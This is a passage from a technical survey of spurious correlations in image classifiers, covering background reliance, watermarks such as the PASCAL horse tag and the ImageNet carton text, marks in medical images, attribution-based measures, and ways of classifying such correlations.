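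Accuracy fell with distance in all 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP. It dropped by 9 to 19 points, or 14.5 on average, between the nearest 25 ranks and the furthest 25. To check whether this was because the distant objects were smaller, worse placed or harder to recognise, they adjusted for these differences, and a decline of 9.9 points remained.

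The distance measure helps explain the result. Suppose, as a simplification, that the object and the background each add their own features to the last layer. The logit of the object's class $k$ is then

$$f_k = w_k^{\top}\phi_{\mathrm{obj}} + w_k^{\top}\phi_{\mathrm{bg}} + b_k .$$

A snowy background produces features that match the weights of classes usually photographed in snow. If class $k$ has similar weights, the second term is large and the background supports the right answer. This support disappears as the weights become less similar. Two classes can have similar weights because they share a background, so weight similarity partly measures the dependence under study.

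Bersch and colleagues show that the decline appears both in the ten networks that supplied the weights and with weights fitted on separately trained image features, although the fitted weights still come from ImageNet labels. When they measured distance by steps in WordNet, accuracy fell and then rose again. The contrast score also relies on WordNet, so two classes with distant names don't necessarily have conflicting backgrounds.

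They then tested the backgrounds without any pasted object. Six representative models named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the right one. Some of the other wrong answers described the scenery, such as "seashore" for a coast or "valley" for mountains. These count as errors because the label named the missing object, but they reasonably describe what is left. Putting objects on plain backgrounds lowered the models' accuracy by only 12 to 16 points, so they still relied mainly on the object.

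Accuracy declined with distance on average, but the effect also varied widely between backgrounds. On 76 of the 260, accuracy tended to rise. The backgrounds that interfered most were mainly natural scenes, while those with weak or positive effects were more often places such as rooms and streets. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them, but they have not tested this. All five groups in DenseNet-161 are natural settings, which fits the pattern.

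Researchers examined what happened inside one vision transformer when it misclassified images. Most of the additional errors at greater distances came from images in which few patches indicated the object's class. In other errors, many patches indicated the right class, but the network's final answer was different. The right class was among the top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that sometimes chose the second-ranked class corrected 4,277 of them and made 456 correct answers wrong, so the network had often detected the object, but the background then changed its answer.

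### Background errors and object errors in CLIP

A classifier may mislabel an object on a new background because of the scenery or because the object itself is hard to recognise. Agarwal and colleagues created the COVAR dataset to separate these causes. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place every object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a city at night. In a check with 41 people, the editor scored 4.86 out of 5 for how well it had preserved the objects.

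A standard CLIP model's accuracy was 23.78 points lower on these 33,000 pictures than on the originals. The drop was more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams), but close to zero for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes. Sea anemones have as typical a background as coral reefs do, so a typical background doesn't always make the model depend on it strongly.

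To classify the errors, Agarwal and colleagues divide each picture into clusters of similar patches. They stop CLIP from using cluster $k$ and record how far the match between the picture and the class name falls. With $\Delta s_k$ as this fall, the cluster's importance is

$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j} .$$

An error counts as background-driven if the important clusters lie mostly outside the object mask. For the other errors, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the right and wrong classes look alike.

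They first applied this to CounterAnimals, an earlier benchmark with an easy and a hard set of animal photographs. Researchers had attributed CLIP's lower accuracy on the hard set to unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the share of errors driven by backgrounds was almost the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs. The hard pictures also differed in pose and viewpoint, so the difference in accuracy is a poor measure of the effect of backgrounds.

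In COVAR, changing the background raised the share of errors driven by the background to 15.6%, while 43.7% of the errors were confusions between similar classes. These figures probably understate the effect of the background. Agarwal and colleagues report an accuracy of 52.2% for this model, so background-driven errors affected only about 7% of all pictures, yet changing the background had lowered accuracy by almost 24 points. Most of the added errors must therefore be ones that the method attributes to the object. A likely reason is that the usual background had helped CLIP choose between similar classes. Without it, CLIP might mistake an alligator lizard for another lizard, and the important clusters would lie on the animal even though the missing background caused the error. Imperfect editing may also explain some of the difference.

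Across 18 CLIP and related models, the background-driven share ranged from 14% to 36%. It rose to between 28% and 51% when the researchers extended the scene so that the object filled less of the frame. Larger models were more accurate but not consistently less dependent on the background. Using smaller image patches seemed to help more. With the same training data, the share was 14.2% for a model with patches 16 pixels wide and 23.6% for one with 32-pixel patches.

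### Attribution outside the object mask

Swapping backgrounds takes work, so many researchers use a quicker test. An attribution method assigns each part of a picture a number $a_i$ for how much it contributed to the prediction. One then computes the share of positive attribution that falls on the object,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i m_i \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, 0)},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), which presents a dataset of artificial traffic-sign pictures, calls this the pixel ratio and states the usual premise, that a good explanation should mostly highlight the object. A low ratio then suggests a spurious correlation.

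To test this premise, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) generated six datasets with 82 kinds of German traffic sign for *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. In three datasets, each sign appears in its most probable surroundings, so a wildlife warning has a natural background and a warning about children an urban one. In the other three, the background is random. The datasets within each set of three differ in how much the camera angle varies.

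Networks trained on correlated backgrounds usually had slightly lower ratios, consistent with the premise. For one network trained on signs seen from the front, the ratio was 0.633 with correlated backgrounds and 0.659 with random ones, so about a third of its attribution fell outside the sign even when the background carried no information about the class.

One reason is that a network needs the border between sign and background to recognise the sign's shape. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of a single shape, the ratio rose by 0.03 to 0.08, whereas removing the background correlation had raised the average ratio by at most 0.026. The networks trained on a single shape also had only 25 classes to learn, so the easier task may explain part of the rise.

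The ratio also wasn't a reliable guide to which networks were most accurate. An older ResNet-50 had the highest ratios but was slightly less accurate than the newer networks. Training on correlated backgrounds improved accuracy on test pictures with the same correlation, but only by a few hundredths of a point because every network was almost perfect. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background isn't harmful in itself and recommend investigating its cause.

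The choice of attribution method can change the result. The results above come from Kernel SHAP, which hides parts of the picture and measures the effect. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients, gave the opposite result for the same comparison of frontal signs, with 0.587 for correlated backgrounds and 0.547 for random ones. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) compares two ways of dividing credit among the patches of a picture. For a fire near a stove, one gave the fire a score of 3.60 and the other 0.85.

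A mask used to hide an object may also affect what a network detects. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists ImageNet classes that a network still detects in the background after a mask covers the object, such as "bearskin", a tall military hat, in pictures with uniforms. But when the researchers replaced a garden spider with plausible scenery and then added the same mask, the network still detected "garden spider" in the background. The mask itself seemed to cause the response, although this was a single picture.

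A high ratio doesn't prove that a network ignores the background either. In an example from *Lost in Context* (2024), the attribution falls on a sofa while the lakeside behind it influences the prediction. The pixel ratio can help choose pictures to inspect more closely, but a background swap with a same-class control is much better evidence that a network relies on the background.

### When the background is good evidence

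Like a co-occurring object, a background can help when the labelled object is blurred or distorted, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Suppose that a brown animal on an alpine slope could be a marmot or a beaver. If the animal's appearance $o$ doesn't depend on the background $b$ once the species is known, then

$$\frac{P(\text{marmot} \mid o, b)}{P(\text{beaver} \mid o, b)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{marmot})}{P(o \mid \text{beaver})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{marmot} \mid b)}{P(\text{beaver} \mid b)} .$$

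Suppose marmots are 50 times as common as beavers in photographs of such slopes. If the animal is a blur that fits both equally well, the probability that it is a marmot is 50/51, or 98%. If a flat tail is clearly visible, and this appearance is 10,000 times as likely for a beaver as for a marmot, the probability falls to about 0.5%. Used this way, the background determines the classification only when the animal's appearance is ambiguous.

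Networks often give the background more weight than this. People recognise most ImageNet objects easily, and Xiao and colleagues infer from the errors on swapped backgrounds that their networks relied on backgrounds more than people do. Even a network that weighed the evidence correctly would fail if the odds changed. In a zoo, for example, the factor of 50 would be wrong because it comes from the training photographs.

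The background is also least reliable for unusual cases, which may matter most. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (2026) describes this problem in pictures taken after disasters. Neighbouring buildings usually suffer similar damage, so the surroundings improve the network's assessments on average, but they mislead it about a collapsed house in an otherwise intact street.

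## Watermarks, tags and other unnatural factors

Unnatural factors, the smallest of the three categories, are marks such as a photographer's tag in the corner of a picture. Unlike backgrounds and nearby objects, which can be genuine evidence of what a picture shows, these marks usually aren't.

### What "unnatural" can mean

A factor can be unnatural in at least three ways: someone may have added it after taking the photograph, it may have no meaningful link to the class, or it may be irregular, an accident of one dataset that would not recur in another. (A mark scattered at random over all classes would be even more irregular, but a network could not use it to predict the class.) A typical watermark seems to meet all three conditions, but most of the best-known cases do not.

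| Factor and class | Added after the photograph | No meaningful link to the class | Accident of one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographer's tag, horse | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Chinese watermark, carton | Yes | No | No |
| Stock-photo watermark, Granny Smith apple | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Padding at the border, aeroplane | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Diving cage, white shark | No | No | Probably not |
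| Hospital's metal token, pneumonia | No | Yes | Yes |

The carton watermark is the standard example, but it would not meet the usual definition, which requires that the mark have no meaningful link to the class.

### The tag on the horse pictures

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-used benchmark of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network already trained on ImageNet. The other, an older method, applied a linear classifier to Fisher vectors, which summarise how the small patches of a picture differ from a set of typical patches. The deep network had a much higher mean average precision overall, 72.1% against 60.0%, but on horses the two were almost equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

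To find out which pixels mattered, they used layer-wise relevance propagation. It works backwards through a classifier and gives each pixel $p$ a share $R_p$ of the score, so that

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

The deep network's relevance was on the horse, while nearly all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse pictures have such a tag. The photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Since the tag appears in both the training and test pictures, relying on it improved test scores.

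When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier detected a horse. Each of these tests used a single picture, but the relevance averaged over many horse pictures was also concentrated at the bottom and in the bottom left corner.

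The tag can't explain all of the classifier's success, because four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped the relevance maps by similarity, a method they call spectral relevance analysis. They found that the classifier used four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, detecting hurdles and other riding equipment, detecting the tag in upright pictures, and detecting the tag in wide pictures. The hurdles are co-occurring objects, so deleting every tag would still leave a shortcut.

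The deep network probably relied less on the tag because it already had features for "zebra" and "sorrel" (a chestnut horse) from ImageNet. The Fisher vector method was probably also more vulnerable because it describes each region of the picture separately, which makes a tag in a fixed corner easy to isolate. But deep networks can learn the tag too. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network trained to distinguish PASCAL VOC's horses from ImageNet pictures responded to the tag, as well as to bars, grids and fences.

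Lapuschkin and colleagues made the training pictures for their deep network square by repeating the pixels at the border, which for aeroplanes usually produced a plain blue strip. The network used this strip to recognise aeroplanes, and a different kind of padding changed its output considerably. The strip was an artifact of preparing the data, but it copied the sky, so one could equally call it a background. The researchers missed it when they looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes, and found it only by grouping the maps.

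### The watermark on the carton pictures

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have Chinese text across the centre, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. A ResNet-50 correctly classified only 48% of the carton validation pictures, compared with 76% of all validation pictures.

To test whether networks rely on the text, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W. They put a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, over the centre of every validation picture. A network that treats the mark as evidence for "carton" should become less accurate overall but more accurate on cartons. Both changes occurred in every model in their main comparison, all from 2022 or earlier. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

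| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change with watermark (points) | Change for cartons (points) | Change in average "carton" probability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| RegNet, a larger convolutional network | 80.8% | −14.1 | +32 | +3.74 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
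| CLIP, ViT-L/14, not trained on ImageNet | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| Average of all models compared | 78.6% | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

The fall in overall accuracy reflects more than the carton shortcut. ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by 7.6 points, much less than its accuracy fell. For CLIP, this probability hardly changed, but accuracy dropped by 4.4 points. The watermark also hides part of the object, and it can trigger other classes, since about twenty classes in GoogLeNet and in DenseNet-161 respond strongly to Chinese text. The rise in accuracy on carton images is better evidence of the shortcut, because covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise. However, ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so CLIP's rise of 12 points amounts to six pictures.

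The text in the training pictures gives the names of carton factories or people to contact there. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that the correlation comes from the web, where manufacturers label their product photographs, rather than from how researchers assembled ImageNet. They found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a collection of up to 2 billion web images. Two versions of CLIP trained on LAION, without any ImageNet labels, improved on cartons by 12 and 16 points when the watermark was present. These findings support the idea well, although the paper only shows examples from LAION and doesn't count how many carton pictures have the watermark.

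If they are right, the watermark is a natural product of how companies advertise. Someone who could read the name of a carton factory would have good reason to expect a carton. But the word "shortcut", which has nothing to do with cartons, also raised the networks' accuracy on them, so Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters more than its content. Relying on its presence is a mistake even though the correlation is real, because companies that sell other things also put Chinese text on their pictures.

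Recent work shows that the problem persists. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) tested vision transformers on ImageNet-W and changed how they combine information from different parts of a picture. This reduced both the loss of accuracy and the gain for cartons, and every modified model relied less on the watermark.

Another approach is to erase the watermark from a finished network's representation of the picture. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, use an adapted version of ImageNet-W, among other datasets, to compare ways of doing this for CLIP and two other widely used models, SigLIP and DINOv2. Each method looks for a direction $v$, of length 1, that represents the unwanted concept. It then removes that direction from the representation $h$:

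$$\bar{h} = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v .$$

Ideally, removing a concept's direction should not affect pictures without the concept. The direction from a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, was especially good at separating pictures with a concept from those without it, but removing that direction still affected performance on pictures without the concept. Knowing which mark to remove is therefore not enough to remove it without affecting other pictures.

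### Granny Smith apples and the white shark's cage

The carton watermark was visible to anyone who opened the training folder. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, found a rarer one by altering pictures. Starting from a picture $x_0$, their method searches among similar pictures for the one that the network most confidently assigns to a chosen class $k$:

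$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x \,:\, d(x, x_0) \le \epsilon} \log p(k \mid x) .$$

The distance $d$ keeps the changes small and mostly on the object. The method needs a network trained to resist adversarial changes, because an ordinary network's prediction can change after tiny alterations that show no recognizable feature.

When the chosen class was "Granny Smith", the altered pictures consistently acquired marks that looked like text. Boreiko and colleagues then found watermarks on 90 of the class's 1,300 training pictures, including 53 from iStockphoto, a stock-photo agency. No other class seemed to have such a concentration of one watermark. The iStockphoto watermark was on only about 4% of the class's pictures, but that was apparently enough to create a shortcut.

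To test this, Boreiko and colleagues added a simulated iStockphoto watermark to the test pictures. For a ResNet-50, the precision of "Granny Smith" (the share of pictures given this label that show the apple) fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. For a much more accurate network, a version of EfficientNet-B7, it fell from 90.3% to 68.3%. That network was also trained on JFT-300M, a private collection of pictures that they suspect contains the same watermarks.

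These falls look dramatic partly because few test pictures show the apple. The percentages are consistent with a test set containing 30 Granny Smiths, in which case the number of other pictures that ResNet-50 mislabelled as Granny Smith rose from 3 to 22. Those 19 extra errors can explain very little of the fall in its accuracy over all classes, from 76.0% to 62.3%. Boreiko and colleagues attribute this wider fall to the lines in the watermark, which resemble features of classes such as "bow", "safety pin" and "reel". This is another reason not to treat a fall in accuracy on watermarked pictures as the effect of a single shortcut.

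They found the cage in the same way, by altering a picture of a coral reef to make the network predict a kind of shark. Choosing the class "tiger shark" made a shark appear at the side, but choosing "white shark" produced only a grid. Many of the training pictures of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver taking the photograph.

The cage is a co-occurring object, like the hurdles in the horse pictures, and not an unnatural factor in any of the three senses. It was in front of the camera, divers use it because of the sharks, and other collections of white shark photographs would probably show it too. Like a watermark, it reveals something about the photographer, in this case how they photographed the shark. The evidence for the cage is weaker than for the apple, because Boreiko and colleagues did not report adding a cage to other pictures to see whether the prediction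 changed.

### Marks in medical images

Photographs of skin lesions can contain rulers, ink markings and coloured patches, and X-rays can contain the hospital tokens that misled the pneumonia network. Someone put these physical things there before taking the picture, so a definition of unnatural factors based on later editing would exclude them. A ruler may even be meaningfully linked to the diagnosis, since doctors probably measure suspicious moles more often than harmless ones. A network that relied on the ruler would then be repeating a doctor's judgement and would be of little use for a mole no doctor had examined.

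Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, measured how much such marks can harm image classifiers. They assigned a symbol to each of five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and added symbols to chest X-rays from a collection of 227,835. In training, 81% of the X-rays had the symbol for each finding that was present, 9% had the symbols for the findings that were absent, and 10% had no symbols.

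They trained two kinds of network on these pictures. One learned from the yes-or-no labels for the five findings, and the other used CLIP's method to learn to match each X-ray with the radiologist's written report. They then trained both further on a small set of X-rays without symbols, which should have taught the networks to ignore the symbols. The test set was 234 X-rays that three radiologists had labelled together. In one version, the symbol for a finding appeared on the X-rays of patients who had it (helpful marks), and in another on the X-rays of patients who did not (misleading marks). The table gives the average AUROC over the five findings after the further training.

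| First stage of training | No marks | Helpful marks | Misleading marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, clean X-rays | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Labels, marked X-rays | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, clean X-rays | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Reports, marked X-rays | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

An AUROC of 0.012 is far worse than guessing. Because of the symbol, the network almost always gave a higher score to a patient without the finding than to one with it. Yet before the further training, this network had scored 0.872 on unmarked X-rays, slightly above the 0.866 of the network trained without symbols, so a test on unmarked X-rays alone would not have revealed the problem.

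Learning from reports did not prevent the shortcut. Before the further training, the network trained on reports and marked X-rays had an AUROC of only 0.165 with misleading marks. Training on clean X-rays raised this to 0.648 but barely changed the network trained on labels. The reports therefore seem to have helped mainly by making the shortcut easier to unlearn. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols were probably more strongly correlated with the findings than marks in ordinary medical data.

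### Looking for marks one patch at a time

The tests above require someone to suspect a particular mark or to notice it in an altered picture. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, a study from Ghent, Liège and two other universities, look for any influential patch outside the object. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches called tokens, 196 of them in the network they used. They remove one token at a time and record how far the probability of the correct class falls:

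$$z_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k} .$$

Because the token is absent rather than painted over, the method avoids the misleading responses that a mask can cause. The main score compares the most influential token outside the object's bounding box with the most influential one inside it:

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \in \text{outside}} z_k}{\max_{k \in \text{inside}} z_k} .$$

If removing a patch of the watermark lowers the probability by 0.25 and removing the most influential patch of the object lowers it by 0.10, the score is 2.5. A score above 1 means the most influential patch lies outside the box.

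Kang and colleagues applied this to ImageNet's validation pictures, leaving out 11,221 in which the box covered almost the whole picture. They compared three networks with the same design but different training. On pictures that all three classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for the network trained on labels and 0.35 for DINO, which first learned from unlabeled pictures. On pictures that at least one network got wrong, the averages were 0.94 and 0.83. In several pictures with high scores, the influential tokens were on a watermark.

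But a high score alone doesn't indicate a watermark. Among correctly classified pictures, the network trained on labels had its highest average scores for "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball", objects so small that almost any useful evidence lies outside the box. "Granny Smith" also had a high average, 5.80, on the pictures that at least one network misclassified, but this doesn't establish that a watermark was the cause. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no labelled spurious correlations to check their scores against.

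The method could also miss the carton watermark, because text across the centre of a picture usually lies inside the object's box, where it would count as part of the object. Such text also covers several tokens, so removing one would leave most of it in place. The test is much better suited to small marks in a corner, like the horse tag.

### Few pairs, large effects

Unnatural factors account for only 2.6% of the examined class pairs, yet adding a watermark to the validation pictures lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. The share of pairs doesn't measure how strongly a classifier relies on a factor, because a factor that affects only one class, like the horse tag, produces no pairs.

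The loss of accuracy depends on how many pictures have the mark when someone uses the network. If a share $q$ of them have it, and accuracy is $d$ points lower on marked pictures, the overall loss is

$$q \times d .$$

Every image in ImageNet-W has the watermark ($q = 1$), and ResNet-50 loses the full 26.7 points. If only one image in a hundred had the watermark, the loss would be about 0.27 points. The carton shortcut barely affects overall accuracy on the ordinary validation set. Raising ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons from 48% to 76% would improve its accuracy over all 1,000 classes by less than 0.03 points.

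How often the mark appears in training also matters. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to distinguish zebras from horses, with a watermark as a sign of zebras in varying shares of the training pictures. At a share of 25%, the watermark changed accuracy by only 3.6%, but its average rank was already about 2.3 among 12 kinds of picture segment ordered by contribution to the prediction. A network can therefore depend on a mark before the mark has much effect on accuracy. At higher shares, the change in accuracy reached 50%, because the networks predicted "zebra" whenever the watermark was present and "horse" whenever it was absent.

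Marks can also become more or less common unusually quickly. A hospital can start putting a new token on every X-ray, and a website can add its name to every photograph overnight, whereas a savannah or a coffeepot rarely appears in every picture a classifier receives.

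## Other ways of classifying spurious correlations

Sorting factors into objects, backgrounds and unnatural marks is based only on what the factor is, not on how it got into the dataset. Its origin matters because, for example, whether a watermark will still appear in next year's pictures depends on how it got into this year's. Other classifications group spurious correlations by what the misleading cue looks like in more detail, whether the correlation exists outside the dataset, what causes it, or at which step of data collection it arose.

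### By what is visible

*MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) introduces a benchmark for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. It sorts spurious correlations into nine types.

| Type | Example of the error | What the cue belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Recognising animals in nature but not in a city | Surroundings |
| Co-occurring objects | Calling any scene with a microwave a kitchen | Surroundings |
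| Texture and noise | Misclassifying fruit with an unusual surface | Object |
| Colour | Missing green or brown bananas | Object |
| Shape | Taking a deformed fruit for another kind | Object |
| Relative size | Taking a toy car in a close-up for a real one | Photograph |
| Orientation | Missing faces that are not upright | Photograph |
| Lighting and shadows | Misclassifying an object in different light | Photograph |
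| Perspective and angle | Missing cars seen from above | Photograph |

Only the first two of the nine types have a direct counterpart among the three categories. Texture, colour and shape are properties of the object, and the researchers who sorted the DenseNet-161 pairs treated them as natural resemblance. The last four types depend mostly on how someone took the photograph. Two classes could share such a cue, for instance if people usually photograph both from above, but none of the three categories covers it. A watermark does not clearly fit any of the nine types.

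The longer list also stretches the word "spurious" to cover a banana's yellow color, which is a feature of the fruit itself and good evidence for the class. A model that misses green bananas gives too much weight to one core feature, which is a different mistake from relying on the fruit bowl.

GPT-4V, a language model, assigned the types. The researchers first ran a version of CLIP on ObjectNet, a dataset that varies the rotation, background and viewpoint of objects, and on several difficult variants of ImageNet. For the final 2,400 questions, they chose pictures whose correct class was outside CLIP's top three or five guesses but within its top 10 or 40. This was meant to exclude pictures with a wrong label or too little to see. GPT-4V then received each picture with the correct label and CLIP's wrong guesses, named at most two of the nine types, and wrote a multiple-choice question.

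Each type is therefore GPT-4V's explanation of another model's error. The researchers removed questions that conflicted with human knowledge, but they report no experiment that changed the suspected cue to see whether CLIP's answer changed. Some errors could easily be assigned to a different type. The researchers attribute CLIP's confusion of a monitor with a desk lamp to the background, but if a lamp stood next to the monitor, the lamp would be a co-occurring object.

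The scores are out of date, since all the models date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4V did best, with 80.9% correct when guessing would give 25%, but it had also written the questions. It scored 85.3% on co-occurring objects and 83.6% on backgrounds, but 67.6% on relative size. Some types have few questions, and the percentages are consistent with only 53 on lighting and 70 on orientation. The paper's discussion lists colour among the easier types, yet all six commercial models scored lower on colour than their average. The paper acknowledges that its nine types are coarse.

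A later benchmark, presented in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), started from errors instead of a list of types. The researchers collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o labelled 1,717 of these errors as due to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases where at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points more accurate without the cue.

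This is better evidence than GPT-4V's explanations because the researchers varied the cue, but ten pictures is a small sample. If a model were right half the time with or without the cue, chance alone would produce a gap of 30 points about 13% of the time, and each case had three models that could pass.

GPT-4.5 then sorted the 124 correlations into six categories, and the researchers checked the result by hand. The largest was "visual predominance" (37.1%), in which a model answers about the most eye-catching thing in the picture instead of the thing in the question. Co-occurring objects made up 33.1%. The other four categories, which together made up less than 30%, were backgrounds (called "contextual cues"), physical properties, visual resemblance and spatial relationships. Co-occurring objects therefore outnumber backgrounds here, as they do among the DenseNet-161 pairs. Visual predominance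 has no counterpart in the three-way scheme and hardly seems to be a correlation with a particular label at all.

On the 124 original questions, all 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. This is less surprising given that the researchers chose questions with a wrong answer that GPT-4o already tended to choose. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. These models are also now old.

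More recent work often studies one kind of factor or drops the fixed list. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) tests only co-occurring objects, using edited pictures that break up the usual combinations. *SPELUNKA* (2026) has one model caption every picture and another extract whatever the captions mention, such as "smartphone", "flat-screen" or "brick wall". It merges words with the same meaning, marks each item as present or absent in each picture, and looks for associations between these items and a model's answers. This can reveal cues that nobody thought to list, but it will probably miss cues that captions rarely mention, such as a camera angle or a faint watermark.

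### By origin

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. World-induced correlations are present in the true distribution of observations, $P_{\text{gt}}(x)$, while sampling-induced correlations appear only in the distorted distribution $P(x)$ from which the data are sampled.

Most sampling-induced correlations are accidental, often because of careless collection from the web, but some are intentional. For example, an attacker can add a small coloured patch to some training pictures and label them all "horse". The trained model then classifies any picture with the patch as a horse and behaves normally on other pictures. Intentional correlations also have harmless uses. A company can plant a similar trigger to mark a model as its own, and researchers build correlations into datasets to study them.

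Waterbirds is one of those datasets, although the survey uses water behind waterbirds as its main example of a world-induced correlation. Both descriptions are right, because real waterbirds spend more time on water, but Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% match. Suppose bird and background match in 80% of real photographs. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time on pictures with the training mix and 80% of the time on real ones. The sampling would cause the 15-point drop, and the classifier would still beat guessing on real photographs because bird and background are correlated in the world.

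It can also be unclear whether a correlation comes from the world or from sampling, because the answer depends on where the classifier is used. Li and colleagues suspect that web pictures of cartons often have Chinese text overlaid on them. The correlation would be world-induced for a classifier that sorts web pictures, but a product of sampling for one that uses a camera over a conveyor belt, where no text is overlaid. In practice, it is more useful to compare the training pictures with the pictures that the classifier will receive.

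### By causal structure

A third approach classifies spurious correlations by the reason the factor and the label occur together. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes them to coincidence or an outside variable, and lists selection bias, unbalanced groups and sampling noise among the sources. These reduce to three basic structures.

In the first, one thing causes both the factor and the label:

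water in the picture ← the bird's way of life → the label "waterbird"

The common cause is a confounder in the strict sense. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that machine-learning papers often use the word for the spurious feature itself, here the water. Changing the water does not change the bird, so the correlation can fail in any individual picture, but it still holds on average as long as the common cause operates.

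Selection can create a correlation between things that have no connection in the world:

a child in the picture → someone uploads the picture ← a rocking chair in the picture

Suppose that a child appears in 10% of all photographs, whether or not they show a rocking chair. People upload half of the photographs that show a child in a rocking chair, but only 10% of all others. Among the uploaded pictures of rocking chairs, the share with a child is then

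$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.36,$$

while it remains 10% among the other uploaded pictures. Collecting more pictures from the same website would only measure this bias more precisely.

Chance needs no arrows:

a mark in the picture &nbsp;&nbsp;&nbsp; the label

More data does help here. If a mark appears at random in 5% of pictures, a class with 20 pictures has a 1.6% chance of containing at least four marked ones, so in a dataset with 1,000 such classes, about 16 would have the mark in at least 20% of their pictures. In a class with 1,300 pictures, like ImageNet's "Granny Smith", the share of marked pictures would almost always be between 3% and 7%. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for a strong correlation in a small dataset, but a poor one in ImageNet.

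Not every useful but unreliable cue fits these structures. The survey also describes a chain in which $A$ causes $B$ and $B$ causes $C$. One can usually infer an earlier link from a later one, but not after someone intervenes. The ruler beside a skin lesion could be an example:

skin cancer → a suspicious appearance → a doctor measures the lesion → a ruler in the picture

If a clinic starts measuring every mole, the ruler no longer indicates anything, although the disease and its appearance are the same as before.

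### By step of data collection

Lists of dataset biases are older than most research on shortcuts. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to tell which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Even when the pictures were cropped to show only cars, a classifier choosing among five datasets was right 61% of the time. The differences between datasets also affected car classification, where average precision was 53.4% when training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones.

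Torralba and Efros suggest four causes of bias in image datasets. Selection bias comes from preferring some kinds of picture, such as street scenes. Capture bias comes from photographing objects in similar ways. Label bias arises when categories are vague, so one person writes "grass" and another writes "lawn". Negative set bias concerns the pictures that do not show the object. When Torralba and Efros tested car and person detectors with negative examples from six datasets, performance fell by about 20% for three popular datasets.

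The last cause is especially relevant to co-occurring objects. A keyboard classifier can learn to ignore monitors only if the training data include enough monitors without keyboards. The keyboard pictures may be fine, so someone who inspects only those may not see how to fix the dataset.

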